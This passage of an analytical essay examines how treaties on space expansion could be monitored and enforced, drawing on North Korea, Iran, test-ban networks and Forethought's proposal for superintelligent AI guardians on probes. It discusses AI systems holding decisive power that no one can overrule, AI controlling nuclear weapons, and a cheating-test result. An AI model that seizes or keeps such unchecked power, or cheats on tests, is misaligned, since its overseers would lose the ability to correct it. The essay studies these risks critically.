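North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let IAEA inspectors in from 1992. It told them it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990. Within months, the agency's chemical analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times since 1989, and American satellite images showed two undeclared nuclear waste sites. When the agency asked to inspect the sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in violation and reported it to the UN Security Council.

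Inspectors took less than a year to establish that North Korea had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The UN Security Council only asked North Korea to reconsider its announced withdrawal from the treaty, because China opposed sanctions. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear complex in 1994, but a war could have devastated Seoul, which was within range of North Korean artillery. It instead negotiated a deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium production, monitored by inspectors, in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

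The freeze lasted about eight years, but North Korea was also secretly working on enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The deal collapsed after the United States accused North Korea of this in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, about 14 years after the first evidence of cheating. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after that test.

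A powerful state can shut down a monitor. In March 2024, while Russia was using North Korean weapons in Ukraine, it vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had tracked violations of sanctions on North Korea since 2009.

### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran had worked secretly on uranium enrichment for about 17 years when an exile group revealed its plant at Natanz in August 2002. Inspectors confirmed much of this within about a year, but the IAEA's board did not formally find a violation until September 2005, partly because Britain, France and Germany were trying to negotiate. The UN imposed sanctions in December 2006.

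Good monitoring was not enough to preserve the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran once the United States no longer wanted it. Iran had accepted strict limits on enrichment and close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors repeatedly reported that it was keeping to the limits. The United States still left the agreement in 2018 because President Trump objected to its terms, and a year later Iran began openly exceeding the limits.

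The agreement included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, so no member could use its veto to stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China said that the move had no legal force, so the procedure avoided their vetoes without securing their cooperation.

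On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations, mainly because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

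The attacks also left the IAEA knowing much less about Iran's nuclear program. Its last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium, 440.9 kilograms, dates from the day the attacks began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency can no longer establish how much there is or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran has also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, but the agency doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026).

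In November 2026 the United States and three European governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" over inspections of its bombed nuclear sites (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as reasons for restricting access (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access*). Rewards for informants can therefore give a government an excuse to keep inspectors out.

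### The 2026 war and the Minab school

Iran's violations helped the United States and Israel justify the war they began on 28 February 2026, but the war was at most partly about enforcement. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) notes that nuclear sites were again among the targets. President Trump named preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the aims, and others included destroying Iran's missiles and navy. Foreign Policy in Focus's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) puts the number of American strikes at 13,500, far more than Iran's nuclear sites could account for. The Security Council had not authorised the war, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members no right to bomb a violator.

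On the first day, two American missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). The title overstates the evidence. Erfan summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed several failures, including flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

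The AI system was Palantir's Maven, which combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, June).

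The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so it is still unclear how much the software contributed. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that the American military had not officially accepted responsibility, but had tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence.

A space monitor could make a similar mistake if it relied on an old image of a site that had since changed use. It would usually have time to take another picture, but not if governments treated every alarm as an emergency.

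### Kosmos 2553 and the veto

In February 2022 Russia launched Kosmos 2553 into a high-radiation orbit that would suit Danagoulian's detector. Russia says the satellite tests how equipment withstands the radiation. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a satellite to carry a nuclear weapon and linked Kosmos 2553 to that programme. They did not claim that Kosmos 2553 carried a warhead, and testing parts without one would not break the Outer Space Treaty. The dispute is therefore about whether Russia is preparing to violate the treaty.

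Russia would have a strong motive. Huber's *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) explains that Russia sees destroying American satellites as part of its plans for nuclear war. A missile that hits one satellite does little damage to a constellation of thousands, but Huber cites an estimate that a single nuclear explosion would immediately affect about a fifth of the low Earth orbit region. Trapped radiation could keep damaging satellites for months or years.

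In April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm that parties to the Outer Space Treaty must not put nuclear weapons in orbit. The resolution contained no accusations or penalties. Thirteen of the 15 members voted for it and China abstained. Russia had already accepted this rule as a party to the treaty, but it vetoed the resolution, arguing that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space.

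The suspicion has since grown. In November 2026 the US Defense Intelligence Agency reported that Russia was developing a nuclear space weapon (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later, German media reported that Western intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite called Sputnik-S, possibly within weeks. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports "unfounded" (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear weapons, doubts that there is evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit (Cole 2026, *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?*). Other governments can't easily settle the matter without an inspection before launch.

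### What separated success from failure

| Case | Time before detection | Time to establish | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | About 5 years | 1 year | Chinese raids and fines, under pressure from other parties | Emissions back to their earlier level by 2019 |
| North Korea | About 3 years | Under 1 year | A deal in 1994; broad UN sanctions after the first test | Nuclear test 14 years after detection |
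| Iran | About 17 years | 3 years | UN sanctions, a deal in 2015, restored sanctions, air strikes | No known bomb, but inspectors can't account for the uranium |
| Kosmos 2553 | About 2 years from launch to public accusation | Not established | A Security Council resolution, which Russia vetoed | Suspicion continues |

Four cases can't establish a general rule, and they leave out violations that nobody found. They suggest that it matters a great deal how much a party must give up to comply. Foam makers could obey the ban by paying slightly more for one chemical. North Korea's rulers saw a bomb as protection against being overthrown, so fuel oil was a poor substitute. A space company that has not yet built anything on Mars would give up only a plan, and a fund could pay it to do permitted work instead. A government that feared that a rival might capture most of the Sun's energy would be much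 harder to compensate. Parties would also have more to give up as lawful bases grew, which is a reason to agree on limits early.

China's case ended best, even though China is far more powerful than North Korea or Iran, because its government was enforcing the rule against small firms. Power protects a violator mainly when the state itself is the violator or supports it. Most organisations able to send thousands of tonnes to Mars would probably be in the United States or China, which both have a veto in the Security Council. If a private company broke the rule and its government wanted to stop it, enforcement might work much as it did with CFC-11. If the government backed the project and the treaty sent violations to the Council, the government could veto the response. A procedure like the one in the Iran deal would prevent such a veto, but other states could still refuse to apply the sanctions.

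Clear evidence helped in the CFC-11 case, where two independent networks measured the gas without needing China's permission. The evidence against North Korea was also good, but it did not produce an effective response. Outsiders could check launches and the heat from a large factory about as easily as a gas in the air. The purpose of a base would be much harder to establish, as the purposes of Iran's enrichment and Kosmos 2553 have been. This is another reason to limit cargo mass or chip factories rather than ban "settlement".

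Late detection did limited harm in the CFC-11 case because emissions fell once production did, although foam made with the illegal gas will keep leaking for years. A self-replicating industry would leave much less room for delay. The earlier travel-time table includes one year for governments to agree on a response. With Iran, about 52 months passed between the exposure of Natanz and the first UN sanctions. If governments took that long to respond to a factory in the main asteroid belt, and their spacecraft needed another 70 months to get there, the spacecraft would arrive 122 months after the factory was detected. If the industry doubled every year and reached the point of no return after ten doublings, as the table assumes, they would be two months too late. If governments took 14 years, as they did with North Korea, the industry would pass that point four years before they agreed to act.

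## How monitoring could put one actor in control

A government or AI system that could detect a forbidden factory and shut it down on its own authority could also shut down anything else its rivals tried to build in space. The advantage of giving one actor the whole job is that it could respond quickly, because it would not need a coalition or a vote. North Korea and Iran both had years to exploit the slow responses of other governments.

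### Does enforcement need a single enforcer?

The worry can be set out as an argument with three premises:

1. Enforcing space restraint takes near-complete sight of anything that could become a violation.
2. It also takes the ability to act quickly, before the point of no return.
3. Whoever has both can stop any rival.

If all three are true, the enforcer is a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, even if the treaty calls it a technical agency.

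How much the enforcer has to see depends on the rule. It would check a cap on the mass leaving Earth orbit by watching launch sites and the ships refuelling in orbit, which reveals very little about how anyone lives. A ban on self-replicating industry requires much more monitoring, possibly including inspections of nearly every cargo and the workshops that packed it.

How quickly enforcers must act depends on how fast the industry doubles in size. If it doubles every year, they may have time for diplomacy, an embargo and, if those fail, force. If it doubles every month, someone would need to have equipment in place, and permission to use it, before monitoring raised an alarm.

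The third premise assumes that one actor both monitors and stops violators. Enforcement requires only that some group of others can stop each violator. If three space powers are equally strong and any two can stop the third, every violator can be stopped, but no power can rule the other two. If one power becomes stronger than the other two together, however, it can stop either of them and they can't stop it. Whether enforcement creates a singleton therefore depends largely on how evenly states share the means of enforcement, and a treaty can't make that distribution even just by declaring states equal.

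The power to stop launches would also not be enough to rule the Earth, because an enforcer with only that power would still face its rivals' armies and nuclear weapons. Bostrom similarly argues that surveillance might let a state enforce any law at home but wouldn't make other states agree to the same law. But in the long run, if most energy and industry end up beyond Earth, whoever controls departures will also decide who becomes powerful.

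### Four powers

Monitoring and enforcement involve four powers: seeing what others do, declaring a violation, acting against the violator, and changing the rule. The danger depends on which combination of these powers one actor holds.

| Powers in one actor's hands | What the actor could do | What might still limit it |
|---|---|---|
| See and declare | Accuse rivals on evidence nobody can check, and overlook its friends | Others can refuse to act |
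| See and act | Stop a rival before anyone has ruled on the case | Others can rule that the attack was unlawful |
| Declare and act | Punish whomever it accuses | Others' sensors can show that the accusation is false |
| Act and change the rule | Ban what a rival is about to do, then stop it | Others can expose the abuse and refuse to help |
| See, declare and act | Police everyone under a law that others write | Others can rewrite the law, if the enforcer obeys it |
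| All four | Rule | Nothing inside the system |

The power to act matters most, because an actor with enough force can seize the other three. The IAEA collects evidence and its board declares breaches, but few people fear it will take over the world, because it has no force of its own. An actor that could collect evidence, declare breaches and also change the rule would be more dangerous than the IAEA, because it could direct other countries' embargoes at its rivals, though it would still need those countries to cooperate.

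### Owning the sensors, data and models

A government that can't afford its own satellites has to buy images or accept what an ally gives it. The owner of the data can abuse this position without lying. In the earlier example, a good monitor raises about 102 alarms a year, of which 100 are false. If 20 of the alarms concerned a rival, the owner could publish those and investigate the rest privately. The monitor would really have raised every published alarm, but the rival would look like a habitual cheat even though most of them would be false.

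Ownership of the monitoring tools is already quite concentrated. Pirate Wires (2026) reported in February that SpaceX had acquired the AI developer xAI, so a single company now launches rockets, runs the largest satellite constellation and develops leading AI models. SpaceX would also be one of the companies that most needed monitoring. Governments outside the United States would have good reason to object if its satellites and models were used for that monitoring.

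Companies may also gain some power over the rule. Phenomenal World (2026) argues that corporate interests increasingly influence the regulation of Earth orbit, from satellite licences to debris rules, and that closed-door consultations now settle most of the questions that public policy used to settle. A company that helped define "self-replicating industry" could make sure the definition covered its competitors' factories but not its own.

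No country has a monopoly on sensors, though. China is fielding satellites that can identify and track objects of all sizes across the Indo-Pacific region, according to *Strategic Trajectories*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. If the United States suppressed an alarm about an American company, China might publish its own evidence. This is a real check, but it works best for the two countries that own the sensors. A smaller country might have to choose which of them to believe, and it would have fewer sources to choose from near the Moon, where good sensors are scarce.

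### A country that launches almost everything

In a November 2026 podcast episode in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord* (2026), former Forethought researcher Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of global launch capacity once Starship is flying. They also discussed whether the country could use this lead to lock rivals out of space.

Other evidence makes a large lead plausible. Elon Musk, who has an interest in saying so, predicted that SpaceX could carry more than 95 per cent of the world's payload to orbit once Starship flies frequently (Sri, Stocktwits, March 2026). Jones (2026) identifies two companies investing large amounts of private capital in super-heavy rockets, SpaceX and Blue Origin, both American. SpaceX makes five of every six launches in the United States, according to *Shaping the U.S. Space Launch Market* by CSET,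 a Georgetown University research centre, so dominance by one country could mean heavy dependence on one firm.

The present gap is smaller by some measures. SCSP's *Space Race in the 21st Century* shows that China launches more often than the United States, excluding Starlink launches. China is also developing several reusable rockets. Abramson, Blanc and colleagues (2026) warn in *Blind Spot Indicators for Space* that the American military advantage in space has been eroding as China invests more. But to match a 99 per cent American share, everyone else's combined capacity would have to grow 99-fold, or about 6.6 doublings. Even if it doubled every two years while America's stood still, that would take about 13 years.

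A large share of launches doesn't by itself stop others from launching. If the United States launched 100,000 tonnes a year and that was 99 per cent of the total, other countries would still launch about 1,000 tonnes, enough for two of the 500-tonne self-copying machines in Armstrong and Sandberg's conservative estimate. To keep rivals out of space, the leader would also need a way to stop their rockets.

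Parrack and Davidson discuss the interceptors planned for Golden Dome, the American missile shield. These would wait in orbit, then fly into a rocket soon after launch. The idea dates back to Brilliant Pebbles, a 1980s design. According to *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026), a history from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, each Brilliant Pebbles satellite would have carried its own sensors, so it could have both detected a launch and intercepted the rocket without separate detection satellites.

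Such a system needs many interceptors because, at any moment, most of them are too far away to reach a given launch. As a rough illustration, an interceptor that travels 4 kilometres per second and has 250 seconds to reach its target can cover 1,000 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers about 0.5 per cent of the shell in which the interceptors orbit, so it would take about 190 evenly spread interceptors to keep an average of one within reach of any launch. Twenty missiles fired together from one place would require about 3,800.

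Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026) conclude that space-based interceptors would be a poor choice for American security. They estimate costs of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars and think Russia and China could easily field highly effective countermeasures. But they are assessing missile defence, and locking other countries out of space might be considerably easier. A country fires missiles in large numbers and may hide the launchers, whereas it launches heavy rockets a few at a time from known sites. The tankers that refuel a Mars ship would also give the interceptors many more chances to stop the mission.

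Rivals could resist. Parrack and Davidson consider jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. If only one or two interceptors were within reach of a launch site, a rival could also destroy those and launch through the gap. China has invested in anti-satellite weapons and in an orbital bombardment system meant to overcome space-based defences, according to FPRI's *Nuclear Weapons in Space* (2025). The Space Review describes a plan by two authoritarian governments to neutralise Starlink. The leader's launch sites are a particular weakness, because its whole advantage might depend on a handful of them. Any of these methods could start a war, so a rival might accept a lock-out it could break.

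The danger would be greater if the same interceptors could also stop a nuclear counterattack. A country that could strike others without fear of retaliation would be much closer to ruling them than one that only controlled access to Mars. Parrack and Davidson discuss whether dominance in space could break nuclear deterrence this way, and Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but not use it. A rival would still have to trust every future American president to hold back, though the forecast itself may be reasonable.

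In *Critical astropolitics*, Havercroft and Duvall contrast Everett Dolman, who developed a theory of how great powers could dominate the Earth by mastering space, with Deudney, who argued that politics in orbit might foster a republican form of international government. A treaty that puts interceptors in orbit to enforce restraint could lead to either outcome. Much would depend on whether several states had to agree before anyone could fire.

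Parrack and Davidson think launch dominance could also shape a grand bargain between the United States and China, even if no space race happens. China would have a strong reason to agree to limits before a lock-out became possible. The United States might prefer to wait until its position was stronger, and by then China could reasonably see the treaty as terms of surrender.

### From watching rockets to watching people

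A monitor could also gain control gradually, as governments expand what it watches. It might begin with launch sites, then add suppliers of bearings and chips because a launch reveals little about its cargo. If a company hid a purchase, the monitor might add bank records, and if engineers designed a forbidden factory without buying anything, it might start tracking the engineers. Each extension would respond to a real failure, and officials would find it hard to oppose one just after a violation.

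Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", a scenario about stopping people from using weapons that almost anyone could make, shows how far such surveillance could go. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass suspicious ones to human officers, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. Bostrom estimates that if the tags cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of world output. He says almost nothing in the paper about the drawbacks, which he considers well known, and he warns readers not to infer that they are unimportant.

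At that price, following 50,000 space engineers would cost $7 million a year, so the expense wouldn't discourage governments from trying, though errors might. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people, as it did with lawful sites in the earlier example, monitoring 8 billion people would produce 8 million false alarms a year. No government could investigate them all carefully, and a dishonest one could choose which of the flagged people to pursue.

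Some kinds of monitoring are much easier to misuse than others. A database that links companies, payments, travel and employment can identify dissidents, while a telescope that measures the heat of asteroids can't. Governments would also want the database for tax collection, sanctions and commercial spying long before it revealed any secret expansion into space. Mission creep is therefore a stronger objection to monitoring supply chains than to monitoring space, but monitoring supply chains also gives the earliest warning.

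### A nightwatchman on every probe

The most detailed proposal for an automated enforcer is Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), which suggests that every probe leaving the solar system should carry a superintelligent AI guardian. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which protects people and property, enforces contracts and does nothing else.

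The guardians have to travel with the probes because a distant government would respond too late. If one civilisation conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not find out for millions of years. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months, roughly the time a nineteenth-century ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to even the nearest star would take more than four years.

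Even if defending a star system turns out to be easier than attacking one, Forethought worries that settlers might race to claim resources and waste much of them on faster probes. It also worries that a reckless civilisation might trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a new state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately. A cruel civilisation might also cause enormous suffering while its neighbours were unable to intervene.

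Each guardian would keep a decisive strategic advantage in its colony, meaning enough power to defeat any opposition there. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of other superintelligent systems so that nothing could overpower it. It or a trusted delegate would audit how the colony used computing power and other resources. It would let new probes leave only if they carried a guardian and obeyed any rules against racing.

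The guardians would enforce a short universal code that protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. The colonists would govern themselves in everything else. They could ask a guardian to enforce contracts with people in other star systems, and the guardian might also collect taxes for public goods. A lawful authority could update the code, for example after a vote to add a prohibition or after someone discovers a new way to destroy the universe.

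Forethought would allow a few exceptions for slow probes and those that can't replicate, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it needs a guardian. Sending guardians later would be risky, because the settlers might outrun or overpower them. The proposal might therefore require delaying expansion until people had chosen the code and designed the guardians. Forethought also thinks it may be good to wait until technology is nearly mature, when people would know better what the guardians had to prevent. It partly agrees with Deudney about holding back, but it would eventually allow the probes to launch.

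The guardians would have to be extremely reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all civilisations and the whole future to be far below one. It speaks of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems each. At the low end of that range, settling every system would require 10^15 guardians, one per system. To keep the expected number of failures below 0.01, each guardian's chance of ever failing would have to be below one in 10^17. The best model in Gray Swan's cheating test misbehaved in about one run in 125. Forethought accepts that nobody can achieve the required reliability today, but hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will eventually make it possible.

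### Forethought's own objections

Forethought's first objection is lock-in, which means making a decision that later generations can't reverse. A code that covers too much or is too hard to change could stop moral and social progress, but one that covers too little or is too easy to change could let a rogue colony find a loophole or alter it.

Distance makes the problem worse. Our galaxy is roughly 100,000 light years across, so a proposal sent from one side to the other could take 200,000 years to get a reply. The expansion of the universe will eventually stop messages from reaching the most distant settlements. The code those settlements have by then will be final unless their guardians can change it themselves.

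The guardians could also share a flaw. If they were all identical, one bug could affect every colony, and no colony could defeat its guardian. Using different designs would reduce this risk but make it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1 per cent chance that every colony has a flawed guardian. With 100 designs, that chance is almost zero, but the chance that at least one design is flawed rises to 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100).

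Which is better depends on the threat. If the flaw turned guardians into tyrants, it would be much better for 1 per cent of colonies to suffer than for all of them to. But if one unguarded colony could trigger vacuum decay, a single flawed design might be enough to destroy all the others, and the same guardians would have to protect against both threats.

The third objection is the loss of privacy and freedom. A guardian might have to monitor every large industrial facility in its star system, and some people would value such a future less even if the guardian never abused its power. Forethought suggests that surveillance could be laxer for small offences such as tax evasion, and that the guardians could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. Switching them off would end the surveillance, but also the protection against astronomical suffering.

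Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees that a guardian would enforce only the narrow code. Without them, Forethought "would probably oppose it". It says that nobody should trust any current government with this power, because technology for catching terrorists can also find political dissidents. But it expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified remits.

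That condition rules out the proposal for now. It is also harder to meet than it may sound, because a proof can show only that a system follows its specification. Nobody knows how to define "astronomical suffering" mathematically, so a guardian could follow a bad definition perfectly.

### Many guards or one ruler in many copies?

Distributed enforcement protects against abuse because separate states can disagree. In the earlier table of attacks, requiring three of six states to agree prevented nearly all wrongful strikes, provided that they judged independently. The guardians would be scattered across the universe and would act without orders from a capital, but six copies of one guardian looking at the same evidence would probably reach the same answer. Their agreement would therefore protect against abuse about as well as one vote.

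Each guardian would also monitor its colony, declare violations of the code and act against them. The only power it would lack is the power to change the code, and any change would depend on the guardian accepting the update. Colonists who thought it had misread the code could not appeal to another guardian strong enough to overrule it.

On balance, the guardians would be copies of a single ruler, at least on the subjects their code covers. They would meet the main point of Bostrom's definition of a singleton, because one decision procedure would prevail everywhere and could prevent threats to its own supremacy. Different designs would make the guardians less uniform, but Forethought wants every design to enforce the same policy. The best counterargument is that this ruler would have a very small agenda and take orders from no one. Most of the power would then belong to whoever wrote the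 code before the probes left, and to anyone who could later send an update that the guardians accepted.

A guardian at a Mars base would raise the same problem on a smaller scale. But messages would reach it within minutes, so people on Earth could correct it, and several governments could share the authority to do so. There would be much less reason to make it impossible to challenge.

### How AI 2040 would share out space

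The nightwatchman idea also appears briefly in a supplement to *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in July 2026. *Plan A* recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and their four co-authors want to slow research, make AI companies more transparent and spread power across more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

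Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes a plan in which the United States and China would first audit each other's AI data centres and confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Other countries would follow the rules in return for shared benefits but would have little real say. Around 2040, once people were very certain that AI systems were safe, they would hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AI. Humans would still make everyday policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse a leader who tried to use them in a coup.

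This arrangement begins with two rulers, or nearly so, and ends with AI systems holding the final power to act. It might prevent a human from seizing control, but if people's certainty turned out to be wrong, they could no longer take that power back by force.

The scenario would distribute claims to cosmic resources widely and let people trade them. Alexander says the team moved this material to an epilogue and a supplement because it feared that Washington policymakers would balk at auctions of galaxies. The supplement discusses a waiting period before anyone could sell a claim, and a staged release of the resources, with 10 per cent now, 10 per cent in a century and 10 per cent in a millennium. In the supplement, the guardians' job is to stop people from seizing galaxies that belong to others.

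*Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects that tradable claims would turn today's wealth into permanent control of the cosmos. It compares them to the vouchers that gave ordinary Russians shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Many people sold their vouchers cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. One alternative is to forbid transfers of the claims. Another is to allocate only the resources within 1,000 light years now and leave each more distant shell to a later process, so that people could correct mistakes between rounds. Allocating in stages would also help prevent one group from gaining lasting control over the guardians, since large owners could probably influence any vote on the guardians' code.

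*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the scenario's agreement on Earth provides transparency without fixed rules for settling disputes, since a majority of nations "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide which AI training practices to forbid. So the strongest countries would only be better informed when they used force. One of the scenario's authors replied in a comment on the essay that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. The author thought even this loose arrangement would be a significant improvement. That may be true for AI, but a space treaty with the same voting rule would give a country with 99 per cent of launch capacity most of the power to decide what counts as a violation.

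### Fearing both the monitor and its absence

Supporters of a narrow monitor can answer that unrestrained expansion is more dangerous. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* argues that a galaxy-ending disaster becomes almost inevitable if there are hundreds of thousands of independent civilisations and no extremely effective government. As an illustration, if 200,000 civilisations each had a one in 100,000 chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one would do so is about 86 per cent. The conclusion depends on such disasters being physically possible, and nobody knows whether vacuum decay, one proposed example, is possible.

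A world without monitoring could also end up with one ruler. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* describes a scenario in which one nation slowly and secretly expands its existing space industry until it reaches critical mass, while other countries are too busy competing on Earth to respond. A monitor that exposed the expansion early could preserve the balance of power, so refusing to build one for fear of a singleton might make a singleton more likely.

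These are good reasons to want some monitoring, but not to accept every monitor. The comparison favours a narrow monitor only if it stays narrow. The comparison also leaves out the option of keeping everyone near Earth for longer, which would delay the need for guardians around other stars. *How to make the future better* favours making new global arrangements explicitly temporary. A monitor that expired unless governments renewed it would be easier to accept than one that nobody could switch off.

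Deudney has reason to fear both a strong enforcer and anarchy in space, since the enforcer could impose hierarchy directly and anarchy could lead to it indirectly. According to Fenwick's summary of *Dark Skies*, threats from the colonies could help a totalitarian government rise to power over the whole Earth. Crawford takes both dangers seriously and thinks better institutions could reduce them, perhaps starting with a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency.

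Under Deudney's republican theory, the nightwatchman fails because nobody restrains it. By contrast, the agency he would trust with part of the nuclear launch codes could only refuse to release them. A similar power to refuse could keep a ship in Earth orbit, but stopping a factory already running on Mars would take force. The later governments catch a violation, the more their enforcer has to resemble the kind of ruler Deudney fears.

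## Dividing the monitoring so that no one controls it

In 1978 only the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites good enough to check arms agreements, and each decided what to tell everyone else. France proposed an international satellite monitoring agency within the United Nations that would collect satellite images for all countries. Under the French memorandum, the agency would begin with a centre for processing images from the countries that had satellites, then add stations to receive data directly from those satellites, and eventually launch its own.

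Most of the cost of an international satellite monitoring agency would have come from making it independent. The United Nations' *Study on the implications of establishing an international satellite monitoring agency* (1981) estimated that the first stage would cost about $8 million to set up, and a system of three satellites about $1 billion. In the first stage, the agency would have depended on images from the two governments it most needed to check. It would also have needed a state's consent to investigate that state, unless the Security Council stepped in.

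Neither superpower wanted even this agency. Dorn recounts in *Peacekeeping Satellites* (1987) that the United States called it "neither feasible nor desirable" and expected endless trouble over who controlled the data. The Soviet Union objected to monitoring that wasn't tied to actual disarmament. In 1982 the General Assembly voted 126 to 9 to pursue the plan, with the Soviet Union against and the United States abstaining, but no government carried it through. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA when France made the proposal, later called the American position a mistake and admitted that Washington had wanted exclusive control over images France could not get.

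In the mid-1980s, Canada's smaller PAXSAT project examined whether countries other than the superpowers could build satellites to check arms treaties. Dorn's *PAXSAT* (1987) reports that the studies concluded they could. One design, PAXSAT A, would have inspected other satellites and inferred their purpose from their orbit, shape, antennas, radio signals and heat. Its engineers also hoped to estimate a satellite's mass from how much fuel it burned and how much it accelerated. That method could help check a cap on mass leaving Earth orbit, because a ship full of machinery gains less speed from a given burn than an empty one.

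Both plans left open who should see the data. The United Nations' *Monitoring of disarmament agreements and strengthening of international security* (1979) described the agency's independence as an essential guarantee of objective analysis, but put off the question of sensitive images. A Swedish idea from the 1980s came closer to an answer by having a European centre collect and process images, which each government would interpret for itself.

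### The test-ban network

The network that monitors nuclear tests works in much the same way. The CTBTO, the organisation set up under the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, has a planned network of 321 stations. Of these, 170 detect shaking in the ground, 80 detect radioactive particles, 60 pick up very low sounds in the air and 11 listen for explosions in the ocean. The countries that host the stations own and operate them. The organisation authenticates and processes the data, and gives every member equal access to all of it.

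Software and analysts at the data centre screen out events that look like earthquakes or mine blasts, but the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* leaves final judgements about an event to the member states. A government can have the centre apply that government's own screening rules, or install its own software there. A country with no seismologists gets a usable list of events, and one that distrusts the list can redo the analysis.

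A member that suspects a test can request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council must approve. Up to 40 inspectors may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, and none of them may come from the accusing or the accused country. They report their progress within 25 days, then carry on unless a majority of the council votes to stop them. The council can penalise a member that makes abusive requests. The organisation has no force of its own, so its members can use it only to suspend a violator's treaty rights, recommend joint measures or refer the case to the United Nations.

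No such inspection can take place yet, because the treaty enters into force only after 44 named states have ratified it. The Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ reports that 179 states have ratified it (*Договор, не испытанный временем*, 2026), but the United States, Russia and China are among those refusing (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). If a space treaty required ratification by every country with large rockets, any one of them could keep it from taking effect.

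A government that owns a station can also switch it off. On 8 August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a military test site in northern Russia, released radioactivity, and within days five Russian stations that detect radioactive particles stopped sending data. Russian officials blamed network problems, and a deputy foreign minister called sharing the data "completely voluntary", according to DW's *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*. RFE/RL reported that two stations had resumed by 20 August. The scientist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five independent failures so close together were extraordinarily unlikely, as Pollack explains in *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019).

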